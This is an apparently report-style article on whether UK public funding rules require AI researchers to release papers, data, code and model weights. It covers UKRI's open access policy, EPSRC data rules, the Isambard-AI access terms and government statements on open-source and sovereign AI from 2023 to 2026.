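# Open release of publicly funded AI research in the UK: UKRI's open access policy and the AI Research Resource

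## Public funding of AI research and the 2022 rule on publications

British public money supports AI research mainly through grants and computing time. The grants come from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that brings together the seven research councils, the university funder Research England and the business agency Innovate UK. The computing time comes from the AI Research Resource (AIRR), a group of national supercomputers on which UK researchers, public bodies and smaller firms can train and run AI systems free of charge. Its machines are Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, and Dawn and Zenith at the University of Cambridge. Both kinds of support raise the question of whether researchers who accept them must release the AI systems they produce, and whether the state should require it.

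"Release" can mean several things, because an AI project has several outputs that a team can publish or withhold separately. They include the data used to train and test the model, the code that prepared the data and ran the training, the model weights (the numbers the model learns in training), and usually a paper that describes the method and reports the results. A reader who has only the paper knows roughly how the team built the model. A reader who also has the code and data could train a similar model, given enough computing power. Running or altering the original model requires the weights.

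UK rules treat these things differently, and the firmest rule for grant holders concerns the paper. (AIRR time comes with conditions of its own, which universities accept by contract.)

### The open access policy

UKRI announced its open access policy in August 2021. Open access publications are free to read online under a licence that permits reuse. The *UK Research and Innovation open access policy* applies to research articles submitted on or after 1 April 2022, and to monographs, book chapters and edited collections published on or after 1 January 2024.

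A publication must be open access if its authors have to acknowledge funding from UKRI or one of its councils. This rule covers work funded by ordinary research council grants, but not all publicly funded work. Universities spend most of their Research England funding as they see fit and have no duty to acknowledge it, so papers that rely on it alone are exempt. A company and a university on a joint Innovate UK project come under the policy only "if, and when, the project partners decide to publish". Likewise, papers from a project whose only public support is AIRR time fall under the policy only if their authors have to acknowledge UKRI or a council.

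Authors can comply in two ways. They can publish in a journal or on a platform that makes the Version of Record, the final typeset text, free online immediately. Or they can publish in a subscription journal and deposit the accepted manuscript, the peer-reviewed text before typesetting, in a university or subject repository. The deposited copy must be free to read from the day of publication, with no publisher embargo, though UKRI tolerates a delay of up to a month while a library processes the deposit. Authors may choose any journal that offers one of these routes. UKRI gives universities a block grant towards the cost, which they may spend on "hybrid" journals (subscription journals with some open articles) only under transitional deals that meet the sector's requirements.

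Whichever route they take, authors must release the open version under a Creative Commons attribution licence (CC BY), which lets anyone copy, adapt and sell the work as long as they credit the authors. Work under Crown copyright can carry the Open Government Licence instead, and UKRI may agree, case by case, to a "no derivatives" licence that forbids altered versions. Pictures and other third-party material can keep more restrictive terms. The rules for books are looser. The open copy can appear up to 12 months after publication, authors can choose from more Creative Commons licences, and some books are exempt, such as those whose only suitable publisher offers no open access.

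The policy comes closest to covering data and code in its requirement for a data access statement, a note in the article on where readers can find the underlying research materials, or why they cannot have them. Every research article within the policy must include one, even if it has no data or the data are closed. UKRI counts code and software among the possible underlying materials. It says that publicly funded data "should be made openly available with as few restrictions as possible", but treats this as an expectation with exceptions, naming commercial confidentiality and the privacy of human participants as reasons for protecting data. Authors must explain any such restriction in the statement.

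### Which AI papers fall under it

AI researchers publish much of their work as preprints and at conferences, which makes the policy's scope less obvious than it would be in a field such as biology. UKRI encourages preprints and reserves the right to ensure their use in an emergency, but the policy does not cover them, so a team that only posts a preprint has no open access duty under it.

Peer-reviewed conference papers fall under the policy if they appear in a journal, on a "publishing platform" or in proceedings with an International Standard Serial Number (ISSN), the identifier for a continuing series. The *Proceedings of Machine Learning Research* (PMLR) has an ISSN, so the policy covers grant-funded papers at the meetings it publishes, including the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and smaller ones such as AISTATS, COLT and UAI. The International Conference on Learning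 Representations (ICLR), one of the field's main venues, states that it has no ISSN, and its yearly volumes carry book numbers (ISBNs) instead. NeurIPS, another large conference, publishes its main proceedings outside PMLR, which carries only some NeurIPS workshops and competition tracks. A NeurIPS author therefore has to check whether the series carrying the paper has an ISSN.

An ICLR paper fails the ISSN test, but the policy may still cover it. UKRI's definition of a book chapter includes chapters in ISBN volumes that arise from conferences, and where it is unclear whether a conference paper is an article or a chapter, the authors and their university may decide. One could also argue that OpenReview, the website that hosts ICLR's accepted papers, is a publishing platform. The classification makes little difference to access, since the papers are on OpenReview anyway, but matters more for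 the data access statement, which UKRI requires for research articles and not for book chapters. Two teams with similar work and the same funder could therefore face different requirements, depending on which conference accepted the paper.

Universities add their own interpretations. The University of Bristol's *UKRI Open Access Policy* says that "methods papers" and "data articles" need not be open access. UKRI's text does not exclude these; among articles and papers, it excludes conference abstracts, book reviews and narrative reviews. Many AI papers present a new technique or dataset, so applying Bristol's wording literally would exempt much of the field.

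### A grant-funded language model

To see how the open access policy works, suppose a university team wins a grant from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), whose remit includes computer science. The team trains a language model, posts a preprint and then publishes the work at ICML.

| Item | What the open access policy requires |
|---|---|
| Preprint | Nothing, though UKRI encourages it |
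| Published paper | Free online from publication, normally under CC BY |
| Data access statement | Must appear in the paper |
| Training and test data | May stay closed, with the reason in the statement |
| Code | May stay closed, with the reason in the statement |
| Model weights | No mention in the policy; may stay closed |

All of the policy's firm requirements apply to the text of the publication. The CC BY licence lets a rival company reprint the paper, translate it or sell a textbook based on it, but gives the company no right to the model. Only the data access statement might cover the model's weights. UKRI's list of underlying materials is open-ended, ranging from code and "numerical scores" to sounds and manuscripts, and a careful team would probably include the weights. But it seems the team could comply fully by stating that the weights are commercially confidential because the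 university hopes to license the model. UKRI also leaves ownership of the data with the researchers or their institutions, who choose the licence.

### The research councils' older rules on data and code

Besides the open access policy, the team has obligations on research data. Each of the seven research councils has its own research data policy, and UKRI has set seven common principles that apply across them. A UKRI policy published in October 2026 will replace both the councils' policies and the common principles, but only for funding opportunities launched on or after 1 April 2027. Awards from earlier opportunities stay under the old rules, so a grant from a competition that opens in March 2027 will presumably follow them until the grant ends.

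The relevant document for most AI research is EPSRC's *Policy framework on research data*, in force since May 2011. Two of its principles are in tension: researchers should generally make publicly funded data as widely and freely available as possible, and the "inappropriate release" of data should not damage the research process. In the definition UKRI publishes, research data are the recorded factual material that a scientific community commonly keeps and accepts as "necessary to validate research findings", so a file counts if other people need it to check the paper.

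EPSRC requires published papers from the research it funds to include a short statement of how, and on what terms, readers can access the supporting data. This applies to its grant holders' ICLR papers too, however they interpret the ISSN test. Universities that take EPSRC money must also post a description of the data online within 12 months of the data's creation and keep the data for at least ten years, restarting that period whenever someone requests access. If a university restricts access, the description must give the reason and the conditions for access, such as signing a non-disclosure agreement.

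The exceptions are broad. EPSRC recognises "legal, ethical and commercial constraints" on release and allows researchers a limited period of privileged use while they write up their results. It also tells them to keep sensitive information out of the public domain. The University of Cambridge's *What does EPSRC want me to do with my research data?* quotes the council's definition of the term. Information is sensitive if its release would compromise unprotected intellectual property, or if the security services judge that release would put citizens of the UK or its allies at unacceptable risk. A university can usually tell for itself whether it has an invention to protect, but it does not make the security judgement. Under freedom of information law, anyone may ask a university for information it holds, but EPSRC notes that the exemptions for national security and commercial interests may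 apply to research data.

Whether code counts as data is a harder question, and the fullest answer comes from Neil Chue Hong, director of the Software Sustainability Institute, who wrote a guide with feedback from EPSRC. Chue Hong, in *How does software fit into EPSRC's research data policy?*, offers a rule of thumb: if the paper lacks the detail for others to replicate the work unambiguously, the authors should share the code. The guide then works through invented cases, and several of them bear on the language model:

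- Colin publishes a new algorithm and benchmarks it against rivals. He should deposit the software and make it accessible.
- Erin's code has commercial potential, and her results cannot be validated without it. She may delay the paper while her university protects the intellectual property, but after publication the code should be available to anyone who wants to check her findings.
- Diya improves a model belonging to an industrial partner. Nobody expects her to publish it, though she might offer it to other researchers under a non-disclosure agreement.
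- Feng generates enormous simulated datasets. He may delete them if he keeps the code and settings that would recreate equivalent ones.

Neither the framework nor the guide mentions model weights, so applying them to weights means reasoning by analogy. Feng's case is a weak comparison for a large model. It suggests that weights are disposable output because others can regenerate them from the code and training data, but retraining can cost more than a checking team could afford, and a second run will not usually give the same numbers. If the paper reports how one particular trained model behaved, the weights look more like Colin's software, and the functional test seems to include them. Commercial value would then justify a delay, as it did for Erin, and a partner company's stake would justify a non-disclosure agreement. Even then, the team owes access to people who want to verify the paper,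 which is much less than posting the weights for anyone to download.

### Compliance

Two researchers, one of them head of library services at the Francis Crick Institute, argued in *Publishers, funders and institutions* that UKRI uses "neither the stick nor the carrot" to get researchers to follow these rules, and leaves compliance to the researcher's "own ethical code" (Montague-Hellen and Montague-Hellen, 2023). They did not expect that approach to produce much compliance.

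Montague-Hellen and Montague-Hellen checked 3,277 article records from four research-intensive universities, dated January 2021 to February 2022, for a statement on access to the data. UKRI funding was associated with better practice. After allowing for publisher and university, articles funded by the Natural Environment Research Council (NERC) had 2.57 times the odds of carrying a statement compared with articles without UKRI funding. For EPSRC the figure was 1.45, the lowest of the five councils with a significant positive effect. For direct links to the data or a description of them, the odds ratios were 4.23 for NERC and 1.83 for EPSRC. The researchers attribute NERC's lead to clear instructions, named repositories and help with depositing, though they acknowledge that habits within each field also play a part.

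Publishers made more difference than funders to whether articles included a data availability statement. Articles in Frontiers journals, which require one, had 383 times the odds of including a statement compared with Elsevier articles. But Frontiers statements were also much more likely to say only that the data were available on request. At IEEE, a large publisher in engineering and computing, the odds of any statement were less than half Elsevier's. In a small accompanying survey (166 replies, mostly from open research enthusiasts), UKRI-funded researchers mainly blamed a lack of time and support.

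All these articles predate the open access policy, so the study cannot show what the compulsory statement has achieved since. Its authors doubted that the requirement would change much, and thought that without further guidance it might become "a box-ticking exercise". The Frontiers result gives some support to this view. The findings are discouraging for AI because EPSRC's results were modest and IEEE's were poor, although the sample did not separate AI from other subjects and the authors looked for data, not trained models.

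UKRI's later work on compliance has dealt mainly with access to articles. The policy commits UKRI to monitoring but specifies no penalty. UKRI reports that the baseline figures it commissioned show a steady rise in alignment with its open access requirements, but that they cover the years before the policy began. It has since assessed how the article policy was working, found areas to improve and, according to its *Roadmap for the open access research information landscape*, used the findings to plan for 2026 to 2030. In April 2025, UKRI put a draft of the new data policy out for consultation (UKRI, 2025), and it lists "the importance of monitoring and evaluation" among the points in the feedback.

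## What users of Isambard-AI and Dawn agree to, 2023 to 2026

A team that trains its model on an AIRR machine takes on contractual obligations in addition to any that come with a grant. The contract for Isambard-AI requires more openness than the open access policy. As of April 2026, it required users to make "all results" freely available and forbade commercial use. UKRI drew up the underlying conditions in 2023 with universities and public bodies in mind, but since July 2025 the government has also offered AIRR time to small companies developing products.

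### The machines and their users

Isambard-AI is much larger than Dawn, AIRR's other original supercomputer. It has 5,448 Nvidia superchips, compared with Dawn's 1,024 Intel processors, according to the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. By November 2026, the UK government's *AI Research Resource* page offered time on Isambard-AI and Zenith and no longer mentioned Dawn.

The first stage of AIRR cost £250 million. The Treasury funded Isambard-AI through a UKRI grant to the University of Bristol that runs from October 2023 to December 2029, according to the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Schedule 4*. *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Narayan, 2026), put planned investment in public computing at up to £2 billion by 2030, including a national supercomputer in Edinburgh and a twentyfold expansion of AIRR.

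The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing runs Isambard-AI for the university but does not choose most of the machine's users. Most applicants go through competitions held by UKRI and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST), according to the centre's *Applying for Access*. BIST took over AIRR from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in 2026. Sovereign AI, the government's fund for British AI companies, awards time to start-ups, and Bristol academics can apply to the university for small amounts. The unit of award is the GPU hour, one hour's use of one graphics processor.

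In November 2026 BIST published an evaluation of AIRR's early operation by the consultancy London Economics. Salmon (2026) reports in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* that universities were the heaviest users, with 414 projects from 43 institutions. About two-fifths of all users said that access had led to new innovations, products or services. Salmon gives no figure for projects that released a model, dataset or code, so his account of the results does not show how much of the work other people can reuse. Under the contract notice on Contracts Finder (2025), the evaluators were to assess whether AIRR improved public access to computing, which is separate from whether others can reuse the results.

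### The clauses on results

Users accept the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Access Terms* by clicking through them when they first request access. This binds their employer, because the contract is between the University of Bristol and the user's institution. The April 2026 version also drew on the project description in Schedule 4 and on the Centre's *Schedule 1*, which reproduces parts of the grant terms that UKRI imposed on Bristol, numbered with the prefix RGC. Those grant terms bind the university, but the *Access Terms* pass them on by forbidding users to do anything that would put Bristol in breach of them.

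Under RGC 14.2, intellectual property belongs to whoever generates it, unless the parties agree otherwise. Under the Access Terms, Bristol acquires no rights over a user's "Material", which covers whatever the user uploads and "any data or computational results that you derive" from it. A university that trains a model on Isambard-AI therefore owns the model, and neither Bristol nor the state gets a share.

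RGC 14.3 then requires Bristol and UKRI, as owners, to ensure that users make "every reasonable effort" to use the knowledge they gain in line with the project description. This includes getting users to promise to disseminate the "useful results" of their research to the public and others who could benefit, and not to undertake the research for "private or commercial consumption or gain". The Access Terms turn this into a direct promise by the user's institution, and "every reasonable effort" does not qualify the promise to disseminate.

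A later, broader clause on subsidy control and commercial use requires users to obey the Subsidy Control Act 2022 and to make "all results" free to everyone, for the benefit of society, "in accordance with" two of the grant terms, RGC 2.3 and RGC 14. The next line bans any commercial use of the system. The ban comes from the access principles in the grant, whose starting assumption is that the system will not be used commercially. The same principles list AI safety research as a purpose of the machine and specify that the government's AI safety team, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), will not use it in ways that lead to commercial outcomes.

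These clauses remove an excuse that the open access policy allows university teams. Under that policy, the team in the earlier example could keep its language model's weights closed by stating that the university hoped to license them. If the team trained the model on Isambard-AI, that statement would raise the question of whether they had done the research for commercial gain.

### Whether users must release weights or code

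None of these clauses mentions model weights or source code, sets a deadline for release, or names a licence or repository. Any duty to publish a model therefore has to come from the general word "results".

The rule that "all results" must be free to everyone can reasonably be read to include model weights. Weights are the direct product of a training run, and the contract's definition of Material includes "computational results". It would be odd for the rule to leave out the main thing the public computing time produced. Releasing weights also fits the stated purpose, since people who could "utilise or benefit from" the research can often do more with a working model than with a description of it.

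The opposing argument is that the dissemination clauses cover only research findings. The contract uses the term Material for everything a user derives from the machine, but those clauses do not use that term. In ordinary academic usage, the "useful results acquired from" research are its findings, which researchers disseminate in papers. The "all results" clause also applies only "in accordance with" the grant terms, which require the dissemination of useful results, so a lawyer could argue that it only restates the narrower duty.

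Code is less likely than weights to count as a result, because most teams write their training code before a run and upload it, which makes it an input. A team that improved its code during the project might have produced a useful result, but the contract does not address this.

The terms do not clearly oblige anyone to release weights or code. A team that kept its model private could reasonably argue that publishing a detailed paper counted as dissemination, but it would struggle to show that it had complied if it published nothing. The guide to EPSRC's data policy has a more practical test, which is whether other people need the software to check the paper, but Bristol's contract has no equivalent.

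The grant terms may also affect whether the paper itself has to be open access. RGC 14.5 requires publications to acknowledge UKRI's support, and that condition brings a paper under the open access policy. The term probably does not apply to users, because it is addressed to Bristol and the grant defines its "Project" as building and running the machine, expressly excluding users' own research. If it did apply to them, a project with no public support except Isambard-AI time would come under the policy.

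Some academic users have chosen to release their models. The FinText team, from the University of Manchester and University College London (UCL), used 50,000 GPU hours to build more than 600 financial forecasting models. It published the models and its methods, according to the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer*. Pontus Stenetorp of UCL wants to release competitive open-source models through BritLLM, a project to build language models suited to the UK, according to Bristol's *Lifting the lid on Isambard-AI, the UK’s fastest AI supercomputer*. He presents this as the project's goal and does not attribute it to the terms of access.

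### Subsidy control and the routes for companies

Bristol's contract links the free release of results to the Subsidy Control Act, which limits public support that gives a business an advantage. The grant term it cites, RGC 2.3, requires Bristol to use the grant lawfully and to make no agreement that would breach the Act, but does not mention publication. Presumably, a company that received valuable supercomputer time for free and kept the results to itself would gain an advantage over its rivals at public expense. Making the results available to everyone would largely remove that advantage.

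A government can also deal with the problem by limiting how much of a company's project it supports, as AIRR's access routes for businesses do. The UK government opened two routes, Gateway and Rapid Access, in guidance first published on 17 July 2025, and larger competitions followed.

| Route | Who could apply | GPU hours | Period of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Researchers from academia, industry and other UK organisations | Up to 10,000 | 3 months |
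| Rapid Access | UK-registered micro, small and medium-sized organisations | Up to 20,000 | 3 months |
| Innovator (closed January 2026) | Teams from academia, industry and other UK organisations | 50,000 to 150,000 | 6 months |
| AI open access call (closed July 2026) | UK researchers and AI developers from any sector | 50,000 to 1.4 million | 6 or 12 months |

Rapid Access supports the early development of AI products "prior to market launch", and Innovator also covered early-stage product development. Both are hard to reconcile with a contract that forbids commercial use and research for commercial gain. The project description in Schedule 4 lists universities, non-profit research organisations, the wider academic community and public bodies as the machine's intended users, and does not mention companies.

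The two can be reconciled in several ways. Schedule 4 takes its definition of "research" from the Frascati Manual, the international standard for research statistics. That definition includes experimental development, which covers work towards new products. "Commercial use" could then mean selling a service that runs on Isambard-AI, rather than developing something that the firm will sell later. Bristol can also agree exceptions to parts of the contract in writing. It shows some flexibility in its own allocation for staff. Applicants tick a box to confirm that a project is non-commercial, but the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing tells those with commercial projects to seek advice from a compliance committee.

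A company that keeps its model private is not necessarily in breach of its terms, mainly because companies also accept conditions from UKRI. Winners of the 2026 competition receive an offer letter with its own conditions, which they accept by logging in to the AIRR portal and using the machine. Those conditions may modify Bristol's rules for firms or add to them. One business user, the drug discovery company Iambic, is building NeuralPLexer4, a model to predict how proteins bind to drug-like molecules. The company's summary of the work, published by the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing, credits a "generous award of time" on Isambard-AI and does not mention releasing the model.

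### The 2026 AI open access call

The largest of these competitions was the UK government's *AI open access call* (2026), in which "open" refers to who could apply, not to the results. The call offered up to 8 million GPU hours on Isambard-AI for work in areas such as medical research, fusion energy and materials science. That is about a sixth of what the machine's 5,448 chips could supply in a year running continuously. The largest possible award, 1.4 million hours, is equivalent to 160 chips running continuously for a year.

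Successful applicants received computing time but no money. For businesses, and for other non-academic organisations doing applied work, the UK government capped the value of that time as a share of the project's total eligible costs. The cap was 70% for a micro or small firm doing industrial research, so a firm whose project had eligible costs of £100,000 could receive computing time worth up to £70,000 and had to fund the other £30,000 itself. A medium-sized firm could receive up to £60,000 for the same project.

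The caps were lower for experimental development, which is closer to the market, at 45% for a small firm and 35% for a medium-sized one. To receive the same £70,000 of computing time, a small firm would need a project costing about £156,000, of which it would pay £86,000. Academic organisations had no cap and did not have to state their costs.

The firm's contribution helps to keep the award within subsidy law, but gives the public no access to the resulting model. Open release was not among the published assessment criteria. Assessors considered whether a project fitted the priority areas, had credible outcomes and needed computing on this scale, how ambitious it was, and how the team would handle ethics and responsible innovation. An applicant could still have offered open release as evidence of responsible innovation or wider benefit.

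The reviewers were other applicants, who each had to assess up to five rival proposals. UKRI then sorted the applications into three tiers and used a partial lottery to help choose among the strong ones. With competition this close, a criterion on open release could have changed what teams promised to do with their models.

### Security conditions

The Access Terms make the user's institution "wholly responsible" for complying with UK and US export controls, the National Security and Investment Act 2021 and UKRI's trusted research principles. This responsibility covers the project's outputs as well as the people who use the machine, so it is directly relevant to release. Export controls can apply to technology sent abroad electronically, and anyone in the world can download weights from a public website. The 2021 Act lets ministers scrutinise, and if necessary block, deals that give someone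 control of sensitive companies or assets. These could include a start-up's sale of its model or of the business that owns the model.

UKRI sums up trusted research as making partnerships "as open as possible, and as secure as necessary", and uses this phrase for both Rapid Access awards and Gateway. The phrase gives a team little help in deciding whether to post a particular set of weights, and the Access Terms do not rank the duty to disseminate against the duty to protect. A contract cannot require an unlawful export, so a legal prohibition would override the promise to share results. Where no law prohibits release, the institution has to decide whether to share.

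Users may send and receive data only from locations that Bristol or UKRI has approved. Their institution vouches for the answers it gave in any due diligence checks. Special regulations and sanctions govern use by nationals of certain countries. Work must not be classified above OFFICIAL, the lowest of the government's three security classifications. Users can handle material marked OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE if they add their own adequate controls, because the centre does not apply them automatically.

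### Enforcement and the current terms

Bristol can suspend a user's access if it or UKRI believes the user is breaking the terms, and can close accounts for a material breach. It can ask for information about a user's Material to check compliance, and may share details with UKRI. Bristol can sue if a breach causes it loss, including damage to its reputation.

These powers are better suited to stopping misuse of the machine than to making anyone publish. A team normally releases its model after training ends, when losing access may no longer matter much. Bristol would also find it hard to show that it had lost money because another university kept some weights private. The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing sets out no procedure for checking whether users have disseminated their results. The grant requires Bristol to give UKRI information on outputs and outcomes, if asked, for up to seven years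 after it ends, but that duty concerns the grant for the machine, and its definition does not include users' projects.

It is also uncertain how much of the April 2026 wording remains in force. By August 2026, the website menu beside the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *End User License Terms* listed only two schedules, one on data processing and one on software licences. It no longer listed the grant terms or the project description, but the centre's *Policies* page still described the Access Terms "with associated schedules" as the governing contract.

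The April text relies on the schedules to define the duty to share results and to pass UKRI's conditions on to users, so removing them would matter. Bristol may have rewritten those clauses to suit commercial users, or just moved the documents. It is unclear which, or whether the promise to disseminate and the ban on commercial use have survived. Current users will know, because the centre makes them read and accept any new version before they can continue. The grant terms would still bind Bristol itself, unless UKRI has changed them. UKRI anticipated revisions from the start. The slides from the *DRI Cybersecurity Workshop* (2024), run by STFC, one of the research councils, made access subject to Bristol's terms "in place from time to time".

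Bristol's contract does not cover the Cambridge machines. Users of Dawn and Zenith see Cambridge's terms when they register, but we could not establish whether those terms require them to disseminate results or forbid commercial use. The national conditions also cover the Cambridge machines, because the UK government applies the Subsidy Control Act to AIRR time on any of the machines.

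## Government statements on open release, security and commercial value, 2023 to 2026

The grant rules and Bristol's contract both allow a university to keep its model private. Ministers could have settled this by saying what they expect from publicly funded AI, but since 2023 they have mostly discussed open models as a regulatory question of whether companies should be free to publish powerful systems. They have discussed public computing time separately, in terms of how much to buy and who should get it. The government brought the two subjects together in 2026, when it set aside some AIRR time for open-source projects and far more for start-ups with products to sell.

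Official statements use "open source" for anything from public code to a model whose weights anyone can download, and rarely specify which.

### Open models and regulation, 2023 and 2024

In March 2023, the Conservative government set out its plans for regulating AI in a white paper, DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023). DSIT discussed open models briefly as part of its discussion of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. It wrote that open-source models could improve access to foundation models but "can cause harm without adequate guardrails".

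DSIT had two practical concerns about openly released models. First, regulators might struggle to decide who is responsible for harm caused by a model that anyone can download and adapt. Second, a possible rule would have required developers to report training runs above a certain size, but DSIT thought that size might become a poorer guide to who had access to powerful models if development became more open. Such reports would identify a model's developer but not the people who later downloaded it. DSIT consulted on both problems and concluded that specific rules for foundation models would be premature.

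In the foreword, Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, mentioned £900 million for AIRR and an "exascale" supercomputer, a much larger machine for general research. But DSIT excluded access to computing power from its regulatory framework, so the plan did not cover what users of these machines should release.

The government's February 2024 response to the consultation, its second document titled *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, was more favourable to openness. The government said that open release had "overall, been beneficial for innovation, transparency, and accountability" and that some openness was critical to scientific progress. It also saw an emerging consensus on the need to explore testing the most powerful systems before deployment, including any that their developers might release openly. The results could affect how a developer could release the model.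 Testing beforehand matters more for open models because nobody can recall weights that others have already downloaded.

The government left several questions open for later policy, including whether certain capabilities should "trigger controls on open release", where to set the thresholds and what damage such controls might do. It said any new regulation would target the small number of companies developing the most powerful general-purpose systems, which it would at first identify by the computing power used in training and by tests of capability. Most university teams would have been well outside that group.

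A House of Lords committee studying large language models concluded that open models offered wider access and more competition but could spread dangerous capabilities beyond anyone's control, while closed models risked concentrating power. The committee asked the government to review the security implications quickly, without stifling competition, and to explore a "sovereign" language model, one under national control.

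Donelan (2024) replied in April, agreeing that open-source AI would have an important role in promoting competition and innovation. She said the government was concerned only about open releases of "the most powerful AI models with potentially dangerous capabilities", and that it would design any intervention to avoid or minimise harm to valuable open-source work.

In evidence to the inquiry in late 2023, published by UK Parliament, the government saw advantages in principle to a sovereign model and argued that public supercomputers would let it acquire one in future. Donelan later judged the market too immature, and said that a sovereign model was unsuitable and perhaps not feasible "at this stage". The government was instead working to improve "open access models" for its own use. It therefore benefited from other developers' decisions to release their models, but Donelan did not suggest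 that British researchers using public machines should release theirs. She also discussed AIRR's energy supply, partnerships with industry, the £300 million already invested and a further £500 million for expansion.

### Public computing time in 2025

The Labour government elected in July 2024 made computing capacity a priority. In January 2025 it published an independent report, DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), and its own reply, the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* response. In the reply, the government accepted a recommendation to expand public computing capacity at least twentyfold by 2030. It also promised a new supercomputer that would double AIRR's capacity, with time for researchers and smaller companies. It said the country had to keep pace as demand for computing grew.

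DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* followed in July 2025, with over £1 billion for AIRR. In the foreword Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, promised "a clear commitment to security, sustainability, and public value". According to techUK, the technology industry's trade association, the government would direct computing time towards high-impact research and national goals, and reserve some for AISI and the Sovereign AI Unit. techUK wanted more detail on how this would work. It also noted plans for an open-source "Living Benchmarks Library", which would publish tests for models but not the models themselves.

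The government had already begun to allocate computing time by priority. Its *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025), published on 30 June, invited researchers to propose short projects in areas the government had chosen. This is one way to get a public return from the machines, since officials can favour work they expect to be useful, but they have to make that judgement before the work starts. A duty to release would apply to whatever a project produced, including results useful to people the assessors had never considered.

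### The case for openness in 2026

AI minister Kanishka Narayan made the government's fullest argument for openness at London Tech Week on 10 June 2026. In the government's accompanying press release, *New backing for open-source AI builders, data centre design challenge* (2026), he argued that the central question about AI was who gets to shape it, as well as what it can do. He said the best tools would come from "people who ship code, share it, and let others make it better", rather than from a few companies working in private.

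This argument claims that developers who can see and change each other's work should make faster progress, and that a technology many people can alter is harder for a few firms to control. Both claims would support releasing publicly funded models. Narayan offered the World Wide Web and AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the structures of proteins, as evidence that Britain "has always chosen to open up new technologies". They are weak precedents for a British funding rule, because no British research funder required the release of either. Tim Berners-Lee, who is British, invented the Web at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, and AlphaFold came from DeepMind, a company.

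Narayan also announced an Open-Source AI Builder Fund of 160,000 GPU hours on AIRR, which the government valued at over £500,000. The fund was for the strongest projects from a weekend hackathon that DSIT had run with the chip maker Nvidia. *Open Source AI Builder Pack* (Alford, 2026) gives the size of each award as 10,000 to 20,000 hours, so the fund could support 8 to 16 projects. Teams also had to pass UKRI's eligibility checks. Some could get mentoring from the Incubator for AI, the government's in-house AI team, to help turn their projects into "reusable public AI assets". Those chosen were to share a £10,000 stipend from Mozilla's charitable foundation.

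The fund is small by AIRR's standards, equal to 2% of the 8 million GPU hours in that summer's AI open access call. The fund's largest award is no bigger than the 20,000 hours a small company could already seek through Rapid Access to develop a commercial product.

The winning projects were also mostly applications. Codeborough helps Londoners find libraries, toilets and polling stations, and WaitWise finds patients overlooked on hospital waiting lists and drafts letters to them. Teams can make tools like these open source by publishing the code, even if the tools rely on someone else's closed model. The government's announcement did not name a licence or specify whether teams had to publish any weights they trained.

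On 23 June 2026 UKRI announced two university laboratories that will share up to £60 million from EPSRC for open-source research. EPSRC is the research council whose data rules already cover most AI grants. UKRI had originally planned one laboratory and £40 million.

The Science of Fundamental AI Research (SOFAIR) Lab, led by David Barber at University College London, is to develop "next generation open-source AI technologies" that run on widely available hardware. Most current systems share a few designs that need enormous computing power, and SOFAIR will look for alternatives. Barber expects the resulting open-source models to reduce dependence on a small number of providers. Cheaper hardware would help with this, because people who cannot afford to run a model have limited use for its weights.

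The British Open-ended Learning and Discovery (BOLD) Lab, led by Jakob Foerster at Oxford, will study new ways for AI systems to learn, including in robots. UKRI expects it to turn breakthroughs into open-source tools and to be "a breeding ground for commercial spin-outs". SOFAIR will also get support for spin-out companies. The funding runs for six years, and the laboratories will also get computing time worth tens of millions of pounds, according to the UK government's *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper*. UKRI initially committed only about £8 million to each laboratory, and the rest depends on an assessment in autumn 2026.

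A laboratory can do open-source work and still create a spin-out, for example by publishing a new training method and leaving the spin-out to sell support or a version for hospitals. The two aims conflict when investors want to buy the trained model itself. UKRI did not say in its announcement which aim should then take priority, or which outputs SOFAIR must release. EPSRC's existing rules would not settle the conflict either, because they permit restrictions on access to data for commercial reasons.

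### Sovereign AI and the commercial case

The government was pressing universities to commercialise research before these laboratories existed. Donelan told the Lords committee in 2024 that the government had accepted every recommendation of a review of university spin-outs. It was asking universities to compare their licensing and equity policies with the review's advice. A university that follows such advice has a reason to check whether a model is worth licensing before anyone posts it online.

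The UK government made the commercial case more directly for Sovereign AI, the £500 million fund launched on 16 April 2026. In *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*, ministers said the fund would act like a venture capital firm and keep "expertise, decision making and economic value at home". It can give a start-up as many as 1 million AIRR hours, over six times the Builder Fund's total. At the government's valuation of the Builder Fund's hours, slightly more than £3 each, 1 million hours would be worth more than £3 million. The fund planned to allocate computing time worth tens of millions of pounds during the year.

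Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* lists four criteria for this computing time: strategic relevance to the UK, a route to growth, technical quality and a real need for computing on this scale. Applicants must do substantial AI research and development in the UK, pass due diligence and obey the law, including copyright law. The published criteria do not require applicants to release a model, its code or its data.

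The fund also seeks a public return through a right of first refusal agreed with a number of the companies, which gives it the first chance to invest when they next raise money. The government said this would ensure that "the public captures value from the deployment of national resources". But the fund would presumably still have to pay for its shares, and the public would gain only if they rose in value. If a company's main asset is its model, publishing the weights could reduce the value of the investment, so a state that hopes to profit as a shareholder has a reason not to insist on release.

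Companies that win contracts under Sovereign AI's £180 million procurement scheme keep their intellectual property, and the fund encourages them to commercialise what they develop. However, for one challenge in the scheme, on the safe adoption of AI agents, the fund prefers solutions that support wide adoption, "such as those built on open-source frameworks". It also pays for datasets and automated laboratories through a separate programme, and wants to give access to "the founders and firms who need it". This means sharing among British companies, which may not involve publication.

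Cosine, one of the first six companies to get computing time, is an example of what this policy can produce. It develops AI models and coding agents for defence, national security and regulated industries. *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 8 June that BT, HSBC, BAE Systems and other large organisations had signed memoranda of understanding to help shape Lumen Sovereign, which Cosine is training on Isambard-AI. Cosine describes the model as Britain's first sovereign frontier model.

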